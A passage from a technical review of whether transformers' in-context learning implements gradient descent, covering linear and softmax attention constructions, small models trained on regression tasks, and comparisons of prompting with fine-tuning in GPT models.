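The attention layer edits the activation at the query token, and with these weights the edit is

$$\begin{pmatrix} x\\ y\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ -\Delta W & I\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x\\ y\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is an affine edit whose added vector is zero. In the example, $\Delta W$ is 1, so the edit changes (3, 0) to (3, −3) and (−2, 0) to (−2, 2), which correspond to predictions of 3 and −2. As with linear attention in general, the matrix depends only on the demonstrations, so an experimenter could extract it once and reuse it for every new query.

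No fixed vector can do this, because the layer adds $(0, -\Delta W x)$, which scales with the query $x$. Adding (0, −3) is right for a query of 3, but it makes the model predict 3 for every other query too. If the queries are spread evenly around zero, the exact vectors average to zero, so the best fixed vector to add is zero.

The same argument holds for stacked layers. Each layer leaves the $x$-entry unchanged, so the changes from successive layers add up to one matrix. For two layers, that matrix contains −1.5 where the one-layer matrix has −1.

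If a model learned in exactly this way, adding a fixed vector where its prediction forms would help little. In a real transformer, however, a vector added earlier would pass through nonlinear layers, which could still make its effect depend on the query.

### Attention as an implicit change of weights

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied a related idea to pretrained language models. They start from an ordinary attention head and drop the softmax and the scaling of the scores. The head's output for an attention query $q$ then splits into two sums, one over the query's tokens and one over the demonstrations' tokens:

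$$\big(W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}}\big)\,q,\qquad \Delta W_{\text{ICL}} = \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^{\top}.$$

Here $x'_i$ is the activation at a demonstration token, and $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is the corresponding sum for the query's own tokens (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning). A gradient step on a linear layer has a similar form,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i e_i\,{x'_i}^{\top},$$

with $e_i$ the error signal for example $i$, which already includes the step size. In both formulas, each example contributes a column multiplied by a row. This correspondence is the dual form of attention, and Dai and colleagues took it from earlier work on linear layers. They call the values $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients" and propose that in-context learning is implicit finetuning.

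The derivation doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the formula for $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ applies to any linear attention head, including one with random weights. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the value matrix computes prediction errors, but Dai and colleagues don't require this of their value matrix. Unless someone shows that a trained model's values behave like errors, the "meta-gradients" are gradients only by definition, like the gradient steps that Dherin and colleagues derive. For support, Dai and colleagues instead compared prompted and finetuned GPT models.

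The match with gradient descent doesn't require dropping the softmax. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) restates a theorem by Ren and Liu in which the output of a softmax attention layer is exactly the result of one gradient step on a suitable reference model. But the reference model is built to match the layer, so the theorem still doesn't show whether a network learns from its context.

### From linear attention to softmax

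The hand-built layer is harder to adapt to softmax attention. A softmax head takes a weighted average of its values, so if those are the example outputs 2 and 4, the result lies between 2 and 4 for every query. Multiplying by a constant could raise the result to 6, the right answer for a query of 3, but the same constant would give a positive answer for a query of −3, where the right answer is −6.

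Von Oswald and colleagues got around this by using a second head. When a score $s$ is small, $e^s$ is close to $1 + s$. The 1 contributes an unweighted average of the outputs that doesn't depend on the query, and the $s$ contributes the part that gradient descent needs. If the second head uses scores of the opposite sign and the layer subtracts its output, the averages cancel.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, analyse this arrangement in more detail and report that training from random weights produces it. The two heads together approximate a gradient step taken after subtracting the average input from every input. Their softmax models also worked on prompts longer than those in training, because attention shares add up to one for any number of demonstrations, $N$, whereas a linear layer has to have the right $N$ built in.

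*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) reports that, for normally distributed inputs, the output of a softmax attention layer approaches that of a suitably normalised linear attention layer as the prompt grows. This gives some reason to trust the linear theory for long prompts, but not for a prompt with two demonstrations.

Another approach is to change the kind of gradient descent so that it fits the softmax. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, did this for classification, where each demonstration pairs an input with one of several classes. They use kernel gradient descent. A kernel $k(x, x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the dot product of two lists of features, which may be infinitely long. Taking a gradient step on those features requires only the kernel. Starting from zero weights, one step on the usual classification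 loss gives each class the score

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{class}} k(x_i, x_{\text{query}}),$$

which adds up the query's similarity to the demonstrations of that class.

They chose the radial basis function kernel, $k(x,x') = e^{-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, which falls off with distance at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. When all inputs have length 1, it equals a constant times $e^{x^{\top}x'/\sigma^2}$. This is the unnormalised attention of a softmax head whose weights multiply the dot product by $1/\sigma^2$. Only the softmax denominator remains, and Dragutinović and colleagues treat it as part of the step size:

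$$\eta(X) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\sum_i e^{x_i^{\top}x_{\text{query}}/\sigma^2}} .$$

The step is small when many demonstrations lie close to the query and large when few do. The paper calls this a context-adaptive learning rate. In its experiments, softmax layers trained on such problems mostly followed the formula.

Whether this still counts as gradient descent is debatable. Ordinary training produces one model and applies it to all queries, but here the step size depends on the query, so no single updated model produces all the answers. The same calculation can also be described as a similarity-weighted vote among the demonstrations, which doesn't require a loss.

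This case suits activation edits less well than the linear case, because the update is a matrix only in the space of the kernel's features, which for this kernel has infinitely many dimensions. For a finite prompt, the practical way to store the update is to keep the demonstrations' inputs and labels, much as an ordinary transformer keeps their keys and values.

Softmax can also match a gradient method exactly with an ordinary finite set of weights, as Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, prove for problems with two classes. Their labels $y_i$ are +1 or −1, and each demonstration token holds the product $z_i = y_i x_i$. The last token holds no query. It contains the current estimate $\theta$ of the classifier's weights, which is right about demonstration $i$ when $\theta^{\top}z_i$ is positive. They set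 the attention scores to $-\theta^{\top}z_i$, and the layer performs

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta + \alpha\sum_i \frac{e^{-\theta^{\top}z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta^{\top}z_j}}\; z_i .$$

The examples that $\theta$ gets wrong, or only just right, receive the most attention. With the loss $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-\theta^{\top}z_i}$, the sum in the update equals $-\nabla L/L$. The softmax denominator divides the gradient by the loss, which makes the update a form of normalised gradient descent. The match is exact and requires one head per layer.

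The argument against fixed vectors only partly applies to this design, because the result of learning is itself a vector, $\theta$, in the last token's activation. For a given starting $\theta$, an experimenter could reproduce the demonstrations' effect on that activation by adding the difference between the final and initial estimates. To classify a new input $x$, the network would still have to compute $\theta^{\top}x$, which Zhang and Cao's model does not do. A vector that encodes a task is therefore compatible with gradient descent if a later layer multiplies it by the query, which attention can do because its scores are products of activations.

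### Does training find these weights?

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist, which is unsurprising for such a flexible architecture. Researchers have also constructed transformers that perform other statistical methods, such as ridge regression and the Lasso, so a construction isn't enough to determine which algorithm a trained network uses. Von Oswald and colleagues anticipated this objection, compared their weights with those of trained networks, and found a close match for a single linear layer.

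Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, approached the question mathematically. They asked which weights give a linear attention layer the lowest average error on the query, over random regression problems with $n$ demonstrations each. For normally distributed inputs, they proved that the minimum is reached by a single step of preconditioned gradient descent,

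$$w = -A\,\nabla R(0),$$

with $R$ half the mean squared error on the demonstrations and $A$ a matrix that sets a separate step size for each direction of the input. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$, the best step size there is

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

Suppose two directions have variances 4 and 1. With 20 demonstrations, the formula gives step sizes of about 0.22 and 0.77. The more variable direction gets the smaller step, which stops the update from overshooting. With two demonstrations, the step sizes drop to 0.12 and 0.25 because so little data is less reliable.

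These step sizes are best on average over the training problems and do not adapt to the prompt. For a single input with variance 1 and two demonstrations, the formula gives 0.5. On the numerical prompt, that layer would overshoot, with a slope of 2.5 and an answer of 7.5, because the inputs 1 and 2 are larger than the typical inputs the step is tuned for.

Training does not necessarily reach the lowest point of the training loss. For a single linear layer, Ahn and colleagues cite a proof by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett that gradient training does converge to this optimum, so the evidence for that case is no longer only that such weights exist.

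One objection is that the layer could hardly have learned anything else. Its prediction is linear in the query, as is that of a linear model after one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves suppose that a gradient step is the best update such a limited layer can make. Finding it there doesn't imply that larger networks would learn it too, so the results for deeper networks matter more.

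With several layers, plain gradient descent stopped matching the networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained. They obtained a good match with a variant, GD++, in which each layer also changes the inputs,

$$x_j \;\leftarrow\; (I - \gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the demonstrations' inputs. This makes the inputs' spread more even across directions, so one step size suits them all better. If $XX^{\top}$ has eigenvalues 8 and 2, for instance, a $\gamma$ of 0.05 changes them to 2.88 and 1.62. But GD++ has an additional number to tune, and the team introduced it after the simpler algorithm had failed, so the better fit is less impressive than it looks.

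Ahn and colleagues partly answer this by deriving GD++ from the training loss without fitting it to a network. They prove that when the inputs vary equally in all directions, weights that implement GD++ can bring the slope of the training loss as close to zero as desired, so they are essentially at a critical point, where the slope is zero. They also prove that the loss can have several critical points, so training might settle at one with a different interpretation, but their three-layer linear models converged to the predicted pattern.

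In some settings, the best weights depart from ordinary gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) studies a two-layer linear transformer whose layers share the same weights, on problems with two-dimensional inputs. With up to 14 demonstrations, the best preconditioner only rescales the gradient. With 15 or more, it also rotates the gradient, so each step goes in a different direction from plain or rescaled gradient descent.

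For softmax attention, Zhang and Cao prove that training can produce their weights, up to a rescaling that doesn't change the algorithm. In the proof, they train one layer to imitate a single step of plain gradient descent, then apply it repeatedly. The trained layer performs normalised gradient descent, even though its targets were steps of plain gradient descent. Language models, however, are trained to predict the next word of a text, without gradient steps as targets.

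The regression problems also leave out much of what makes a language prompt difficult. They come from a known family, and the network trains on nothing else. For the antonym prompt, nobody has specified which vectors would be the inputs and outputs, or what the loss would be.

Gradient descent fails on this prompt under the most direct translation, which is to learn a linear map from each word's vector to its opposite's. Starting from zero weights, every gradient step adds multiples of the demonstrated outputs, so the prediction for "fast" is always a weighted sum of the vectors for "cold" and "short". No matter how many layers take part, the model can produce "slow" only if its vector is close to such a sum. For gradient descent to explain this prompt, the features or the starting weights would already have to contain most of what the model knows about opposites, and the demonstrations would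 only have to select that knowledge.

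## Small transformers trained on tasks with known answers

Researchers train small transformers on problems that statisticians know how to solve, then compare the models' predictions with those of known methods to find out which algorithms training produces. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) introduced this design in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, mainly with linear functions.

Each training prompt used a new random weight vector $w$ and random inputs $x_i$, each with 20 entries, and the outputs were $y_i = w^{\top}x_i$. The prompt contained only numbers, with no text, and listed the pairs in order as $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. The transformer learned to predict each output from its input and the pairs before it. The network had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, and it trained on 32 million prompts. The numerical prompt (1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →) is a one-dimensional problem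 of this type.

Twenty noiseless examples determine 20 weights exactly, so least squares makes no error after that. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Estimating $w$ by averaging the products $y_i x_i$ did far worse. One gradient step of size 1 from zero weights gives the same estimate, so the network was doing more than a single such step.

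Memorisation can't explain this accuracy. On a new problem, even the best of the 32 million weight vectors from training would give an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 different weight vectors. The best of those would give an error of about 0.5, yet this network was nearly as accurate as the one trained on 32 million.

But the network didn't learn least squares in full generality. Least squares gives the right answer whatever the scale of the inputs. When the inputs were three times as large as in training, the transformer's error with 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58, and when they were a third as large, it rose to 0.30. Changing the scale of $w$ had less effect, and tripling it raised the error to only 0.028.

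The comparison also depends on having the right candidate algorithm. Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. With 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12. XGBoost, a standard program for learning trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which are all these trees test. No algorithm in the comparison did as well as the transformer, so its method remains unknown.

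Researchers control the training data in these experiments and know the best possible answer, so they can identify an algorithm that fits a network's behaviour if there is a good candidate. The experiments can't show that a language model trained on text uses the same algorithm. Garg and colleagues leave open how far large language models learn from examples in this way.

### Comparing the weights as well as the predictions

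Von Oswald and colleagues built weights by hand that make a single linear attention layer perform one gradient step. They then trained a layer of this kind on problems with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs, and compared it with a gradient step whose size they had chosen by searching for the best value on 10,000 problems. On another 10,000 problems, the trained layer and the gradient step had the same error, and the linear models they fitted to the examples were almost identical.

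The team ran three further tests to check whether the algorithms matched too. They first rescaled the trained weights, which doesn't change what a linear layer computes, and averaged them with the hand-built ones. The averaged layer performed as well as either original. Averaging two unrelated solutions would be unlikely to produce a layer that performed this well.

They then gave the layer larger inputs than in training. A gradient step tuned for small inputs overshoots on large ones, and the trained layer's error rose by the same amount as the gradient step's. This match is stronger evidence of gradient descent than success on familiar data, because few other methods would fail in exactly this way. Finally, they applied the trained layer repeatedly, scaling each update by 0.75. The error fell just as it does with repeated gradient steps, although the layer had been trained to be applied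 only once.

The evidence is weaker for deeper networks. To match a five-layer linear network, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune ten numbers in GD++, their variant of gradient descent. The predictions still agreed closely, but averaging the trained and constructed weights in the same simple way now increased the error, so the direct link between the two sets of weights was gone. Agreement was also worse with softmax attention and normalisation, which standard transformers use. In one-layer softmax models, He and colleagues found that several heads have strictly lower error than one, which fits the arrangement in which a second head cancels the first one's unwanted average.

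These von Oswald networks received each input and its output in one token. When the team put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to match one gradient step rather than two. Just before its error dropped, the first layer's output at each token began to depend strongly on the neighbouring token. This suggests that the first layer was merging each input with its output and the second was taking the gradient step, as in the construction. Training failed when the first layer used linear attention, so that layer had to use softmax. Training also took about ten times as long.

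### How depth and noise change the best match

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared full transformers with several candidate algorithms. Their main problems had eight-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. They measured how much the transformer's predictions differed from each algorithm's. They also fitted a linear function to the transformer's answers on many extra queries and compared its weights with those that each algorithm finds.

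The best network had 16 layers, and its predictions stayed within a squared difference of 0.01 from those of least squares for almost any number of examples. The agreement held even with fewer than eight examples, when many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. The convention in least squares is to use the shortest of these vectors, and the transformer's answers implied the same choice. That choice is sensible here because the true weights were drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, which makes short vectors more likely.

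With noise in the outputs, the best match became ridge regression, which pulls the estimated weights towards zero:

$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y .$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs and $Y$ lists the outputs. For the numerical prompt, $X^{\top}X$ is 1 + 4 = 5 and $X^{\top}Y$ is 2 + 8 = 10, so the slope is $10/(5+\lambda)$. A $\lambda$ of 0 gives least squares and the answer 6. A $\lambda$ of 1 lowers the slope to 1.67 and the answer to 5, because some of the steepness may be due to noise. In theory, the best $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights. This $\lambda$ also best described the transformer at every combination of noise and weight variance that Akyürek and colleagues tried.

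This result doesn't show which algorithm the network uses, because any network that trains successfully will end up near the optimal predictor. Networks too small to reach the optimum can be more revealing, because different algorithms fall short of it in different ways.

On problems without noise, the algorithm that best matched the transformer changed with depth. One-layer transformers were closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. The poor fit at one layer may be partly because inputs and outputs were separate tokens, and a one-layer transformer has no earlier layer to merge them.

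The match with ridge regression at two to four layers is also ambiguous, because stopping gradient descent early often has a similar effect to shrinking the weights. In the numerical example, two gradient steps gave a slope of 1.5, and ridge regression gives the same slope with a $\lambda$ of 1.67. Akyürek and colleagues' candidates included one gradient step on all the examples and a single pass through them one by one, but not several full steps, so the comparison can't show whether the transformers were using ridge regression or several steps of gradient descent.

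They also examined a trained network's activations with probes, which are small additional networks trained to predict a chosen quantity from the activations. One target was $X^{\top}Y$, which is 10 in the numerical prompt, and the other was the least-squares weight vector, which is 2. On four-dimensional problems, the probes could recover $X^{\top}Y$ from about layer 7 and the weight vector from about layer 12. The probes were considerably worse at recovering $X^{\top}Y$ from a control network whose task never changed, so that it could do the task without learning anything from its prompt.

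The order is what one would expect if the network computes the weights from $X^{\top}Y$. But gradient descent and ridge regression both need that quantity, so finding it doesn't favour either. A successful probe also doesn't show that later layers use what it finds. Only an edit to the encoded weights could test that. Such an edit might be hard to design, because probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, which means that the network stores both $X^{\top}Y$ and the weights nonlinearly. Adding a fixed vector to the activation might then not shift the encoded weights by a fixed amount.

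### First-order and second-order methods

Another way to identify an algorithm is to measure how fast it approaches the answer. Gradient descent is a first-order method, meaning each step uses only the slope of the error. A second-order method also uses the curvature, which is how quickly that slope changes with the weights. In linear regression, the curvature comes from the matrix $S = X^{\top}X$.

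Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared transformers with both types. Their main second-order method was iterative Newton, which repeatedly improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S$:

$$M \leftarrow 2M - MSM, \qquad w = M X^{\top}y .$$

For the numerical prompt, $S$ is 5 and $X^{\top}y$ is 10. If $M$ starts at 0.1, the first slope is 1.0, the same as after one step of the gradient descent in the earlier example. Each gradient step halves the remaining error, whereas each Newton iteration squares it (as a fraction of the true slope):

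| Newton iterations | Slope | Remaining error | Gradient steps needed for the same slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.875 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.992 | 1/256 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.99997 | 1/65,536 | 16 |

A better step size would solve this one-dimensional problem in one step. With several input directions, though, the same step size has to work for all of them. Suppose $S$ is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A step size of 1/100 solves the first direction in one step, but removes only 1% of the remaining error in the second per step, so reducing that error to a thousandth takes almost 700 steps. A step size above 2/100 would make the first direction diverge. Newton's method needs ten iterations from the same starting point.

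In general, to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the number of steps grows in proportion to

$$\kappa \log(1/\varepsilon) \;\text{ for gradient descent,} \qquad \log\kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon) \;\text{ for Newton,}$$

where $\kappa$, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

Fu and colleagues used the same type of network and training as Garg and colleagues. They froze the trained weights and fitted a new output map to each layer to get a prediction from it. For each layer, they then found how many Newton iterations, and how many gradient steps, produced errors most similar to the layer's own.

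From layer 3 to layer 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The equivalent number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers gave essentially the least-squares answer.

The contrast was greater on problems with a condition number of 100. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge, while the 12-layer transformer performed about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method. The directions with high and low variance changed randomly from prompt to prompt, so the network couldn't have used a fixed correction stored in its weights.

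These results are strong evidence that the networks don't take one plain gradient step per layer. They don't show that the networks use Newton's method specifically, because BFGS, another method that uses curvature, showed a similar pattern. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method. They also prove that a transformer can run Newton's method at one iteration per layer, with eight extra layers to prepare the data and read out the result. But the trained network progressed about three times as fast as this construction would, so it probably isn't using it.

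Fu and colleagues also disagree with von Oswald and colleagues less than the names of their methods suggest. GD++ corrects for curvature too, by evening out the inputs at every layer, and Fu and colleagues cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent is as fast as a second-order method. The evidence rules out plain gradient descent but not a modified form. It also relies on output maps that the researchers fitted at each layer. These maps measure how good a prediction can be extracted at that layer, but the original network makes a prediction only at the end.

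### The starting guess

In the experiments above, the true weights were equally likely to be positive or negative, so zero was a reasonable place for gradient descent to start. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied tasks where the average weight isn't zero in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*. If the slopes in training average 2, for example, a good learner should start with a guess of 6 for the query 3 and use the demonstrations to correct it. It is then natural to compare the transformer with a gradient step that starts from the average weights.

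Linear attention can't reproduce this step if the query token starts with 0 in place of its unknown output. The layer can only add amounts that depend on the demonstrations, such as the query times their mean squared input times a constant. With inputs of variance 1, a constant of 2 gives the right initial guess on average. But in the numerical prompt the mean squared input is 2.5, so the guess for a query of 3 would be 15 instead of 6.

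For inputs with $d$ entries, Xie and colleagues prove that adding heads beyond $d+1$ brings no further improvement. In experiments with ten-dimensional inputs, the error stopped falling at 11 heads and remained higher than the gradient step's. The gap grew in proportion to the squared length of the average weight vector. When they instead filled the query's empty entry with a trainable guess, $y_q = w^{\top}x_q$, a single head matched gradient descent again.

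This limitation applies to attention alone. Xie and colleagues cite related work by Zhang, Wu and Bartlett in which a linear feed-forward part lets the network learn a starting point, although the best such network takes something closer to a Newton step. A full transformer could therefore form an initial guess from its weights and use the demonstrations to adjust it. A zero-shot run would then already contain the guess, and an activation edit would only need to supply the adjustment.

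Xie and colleagues also tried the idea on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, by giving them ten rated sentence pairs and asking them to rate how similar two other sentences were. Including guesses from a small separate model reduced the error in both. But those guesses contain useful information about the sentences and would help almost any method of learning from examples, so the improvement isn't much evidence that the models use gradient descent.

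### Recalling known tasks and solving new ones

The algorithm a network learns also depends on how many tasks it is trained on. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) generated all the training prompts from a fixed collection of $M$ weight vectors. The inputs had eight entries, each prompt had up to 16 examples, and the outputs contained noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$.

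A network can approach these prompts in two ways. It can assume that the task is one of the $M$ it has seen, and average their weight vectors according to how well each fits the examples:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

Or it can allow any weight vector from the Gaussian distribution that generated the collection, in which case ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2$ is best.

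These strategies give different answers to the numerical prompt. Suppose a network was trained only on slopes of 1.5 and 3. The squared errors on the two demonstrations total 1.25 for slope 1.5 and 5 for slope 3, so the formula gives over 99.9% of the weight to 1.5, and the answer for the input 3 is 4.5. Ridge regression gives a slope of 10/5.25, or 1.90, and an answer of 5.7, which is much closer to the correct answer of 6.

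When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformers recalled those tasks, making nearly optimal predictions on them and poor ones on new tasks. With more training tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, or roughly 16,000 and 33,000. Additional training data from the same tasks brought networks below the threshold closer to recall and networks above it closer to ridge regression.

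The behaviour above the threshold is surprising because recall gives the lowest possible training error for any finite collection of tasks. The networks were slightly less accurate on their training tasks than recall would have been, but they could solve new ones. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain in-context learning. The threshold was higher for larger networks and for problems with more dimensions, and lower with stronger weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small during training.

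Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same shift in linear regression, in a classification task and in a problem about drawing coloured balls from urns. In the urn problem, the network receives a series of draws and predicts the next one. For example, a network might train on two urns, one with 50% red balls and one with 90%, and then receive three red balls and one blue. If its prediction is based on the balls coming from one of those urns, the probability of red is about 72%. If it is based on every mixture of the two colours being equally likely beforehand, the probability is $(3+1)/(4+2)$, or 67%.

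In all three settings, training on more tasks moved the networks from recalling their training tasks to using a general solution. With an intermediate number of tasks, longer training could reverse this. The network first learned the general solution, then switched to recalling its training tasks and became worse at new ones.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both effects as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Recall is more accurate on the training tasks, but the network must store every one of them, which adds more complexity as the number of tasks grows. Longer training gives the gain in accuracy more time to outweigh that complexity. They turned this idea into a formula with three adjustable numbers, which predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. The formula doesn't use the networks' weights, so it describes which predictions a network makes but not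 how it computes them.

They call both strategies Bayesian, whereas Raventós and colleagues use the word only when the prior is limited to the tasks seen in training. The two groups' findings still agree.

A language model's training text contains an unknown number of tasks in unknown proportions, so nobody can tell from the text alone which strategy to expect. An algorithm found in a small network trained on millions of different lines may therefore be weak evidence of how a language model handles the antonym prompt, or even the numerical one.

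### Task vectors in models trained from scratch

Small networks also provide a test of the task-vector account. If transformers naturally learn in context by compressing the demonstrations into one vector, such vectors should appear in any network that learns in context. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, looked for them in transformers trained from scratch on synthetic tasks. They found some, but these were often noisy or weak, and the task information wasn't always in one place.

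They then added a second training loss. It rewards the network for answering a query correctly when its only information about the task is an activation taken from a chosen place in a prompt with demonstrations. With this loss, strong task vectors formed at that place.

So a transformer can learn from demonstrations without storing the task in a single strong vector, but ordinary transformers can store it that way if training encourages it. A model in which a task vector works poorly may still be learning from its demonstrations. The relevant information may be spread across several tokens or layers, so an edit at one position would miss part of it.

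## Comparing prompting with fine-tuning in pretrained language models

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a small set of new examples. If a language model performs gradient descent on the demonstrations in its prompt, prompting it with them should have much the same effect as fine-tuning it on them. To test this with the antonym prompt, researchers can give one copy of the model "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →". They can fine-tune another copy on "hot → cold" and "tall → short", then give it "fast →" alone, and compare the two copies' answers and activations.

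This comparison tests a stronger claim than the one von Oswald and colleagues made, because fine-tuning takes gradient steps on the language model's own weights rather than on those of a small linear model. The results could be very different even if both procedures can be called gradient descent.

### The comparison of 2022

Dai and colleagues, who had rewritten linear attention as an implicit change of weights, tested two GPT-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They used six classification datasets: four on sentiment or subjectivity, one on news topics, and one on whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt had up to 32 examples.

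The fine-tuning was designed to be as close to prompting as possible. It used the same examples in the same format and order, took one training step per example, and changed only the matrices that compute keys and values. Even so, prompting helped much more. Across the six datasets, the smaller model's accuracy averaged 55% with no examples, 64% after fine-tuning, and 76% with the examples in the prompt.

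The argument for a shared mechanism came from four other measures:

| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Cosine similarity between the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity between attention scores on the query's tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
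| Rank correlation between attention to the example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

A correction is a test input that the model got wrong with no demonstrations and right after fine-tuning. The last measure needed a workaround because a fine-tuned model has no demonstrations in its prompt to attend to. Dai and colleagues recorded the attention queries at the example tokens during training, then took their dot products with the attention query at the end of the new prompt.

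They called the results strong evidence that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning, but the evidence is weaker than that. A cosine similarity of 0.2 is well above chance for long vectors, but it means only 4% of the squared length of one change lies along the direction of the other. Prompting also got right a high share of the queries that fine-tuning corrected, partly because it got most queries right anyway. On the film-review dataset SST-2, the smaller model, when prompted, got 92.7% of all queries right and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected.

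Dai and colleagues also modified attention to imitate momentum, a technique that speeds up gradient descent by carrying part of the earlier steps into each new one. In a model with 350 million weights, this raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They took the result as further support for their view. But the change also gives recent tokens more influence, as they point out, and that could raise accuracy whatever the mechanism is.

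### Better measures and an untrained model

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-weight model and found a flaw in how Dai and colleagues had measured changes in attention output. The original method scaled every output to length 1 before subtracting the zero-shot output, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

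Suppose the zero-shot output is (1, 0, 0). Prompting adds (0, √3, 0) and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, √3). These changes are at right angles, so their cosine similarity should be 0. Both new outputs have length 2, so scaling turns them into (½, √3/2, 0) and (½, 0, √3/2). Subtracting the zero-shot output leaves

$$\left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, 0\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \left(-\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

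which have a cosine similarity of ¼. The scaling has shrunk the first entry in both cases, and the measure counts that as a shared change. Two large random changes to a long vector are also nearly at right angles, so they would score about ¼ as well, more than the averages in the original study. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The comparison of attention scores was also flawed, because prompted and fine-tuned models start from the same weights and so have similar attention before either has learned anything. When Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in attention instead, the similarity dropped from 0.435 to 0.267.

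They also took the same measurements on a network with random weights. Such a network can't learn from demonstrations, so any resemblance between prompting it and fine-tuning it can't come from a learned algorithm. Prompting and fine-tuning changed its attention outputs with an average similarity of about 0.09 over five datasets, the same as in the trained model. The changes in attention scores were more similar in the trained model (0.22) than in the random one (0.15), although much of the difference came from one dataset. The evidence against the original interpretation is therefore strong for attention outputs but weaker for attention scores.

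### Information from later layers

Deutch and colleagues also raised an objection that doesn't depend on any measurement. In a three-layer network, information moves like this:

> Prompting: demonstrations → layer 1 → layer 2 → layer 3 → answer
>
> Fine-tuning, forward pass: example → layer 1 → layer 2 → layer 3 → error
>
> Fine-tuning, backward pass: layer 1 ← layer 2 ← layer 3 ← error

In a forward pass, layer 2 can use only what layer 1 has computed. Deutch and colleagues call this restriction layer causality. Fine-tuning violates it. The error passes back through layer 3 before it reaches layer 2, so the update to layer 2 depends on layer 3.

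The gradient update to one layer can depend on the weights of later layers. For example, a network with two weights multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. The input is 1, the target is 6 and $a$ is 1. If $b$ is 3, the output is 3, which is too low, and a gradient step raises $a$. If $b$ is −3, the output is −3, which is also too low, but a gradient step lowers $a$. The update changes sign even though the example and the first layer are the same in both cases.

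The objection doesn't prove impossibility, because a pretrained model's weights are fixed and its early layers could therefore contain a built-in approximation of the later ones. Deutch and colleagues cite work by Panigrahi and colleagues on how a transformer can run the backward pass of a smaller transformer inside its own forward pass, but they know of no sign that real models do this. The objection also doesn't apply to the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, in which no layer needs information from later ones.

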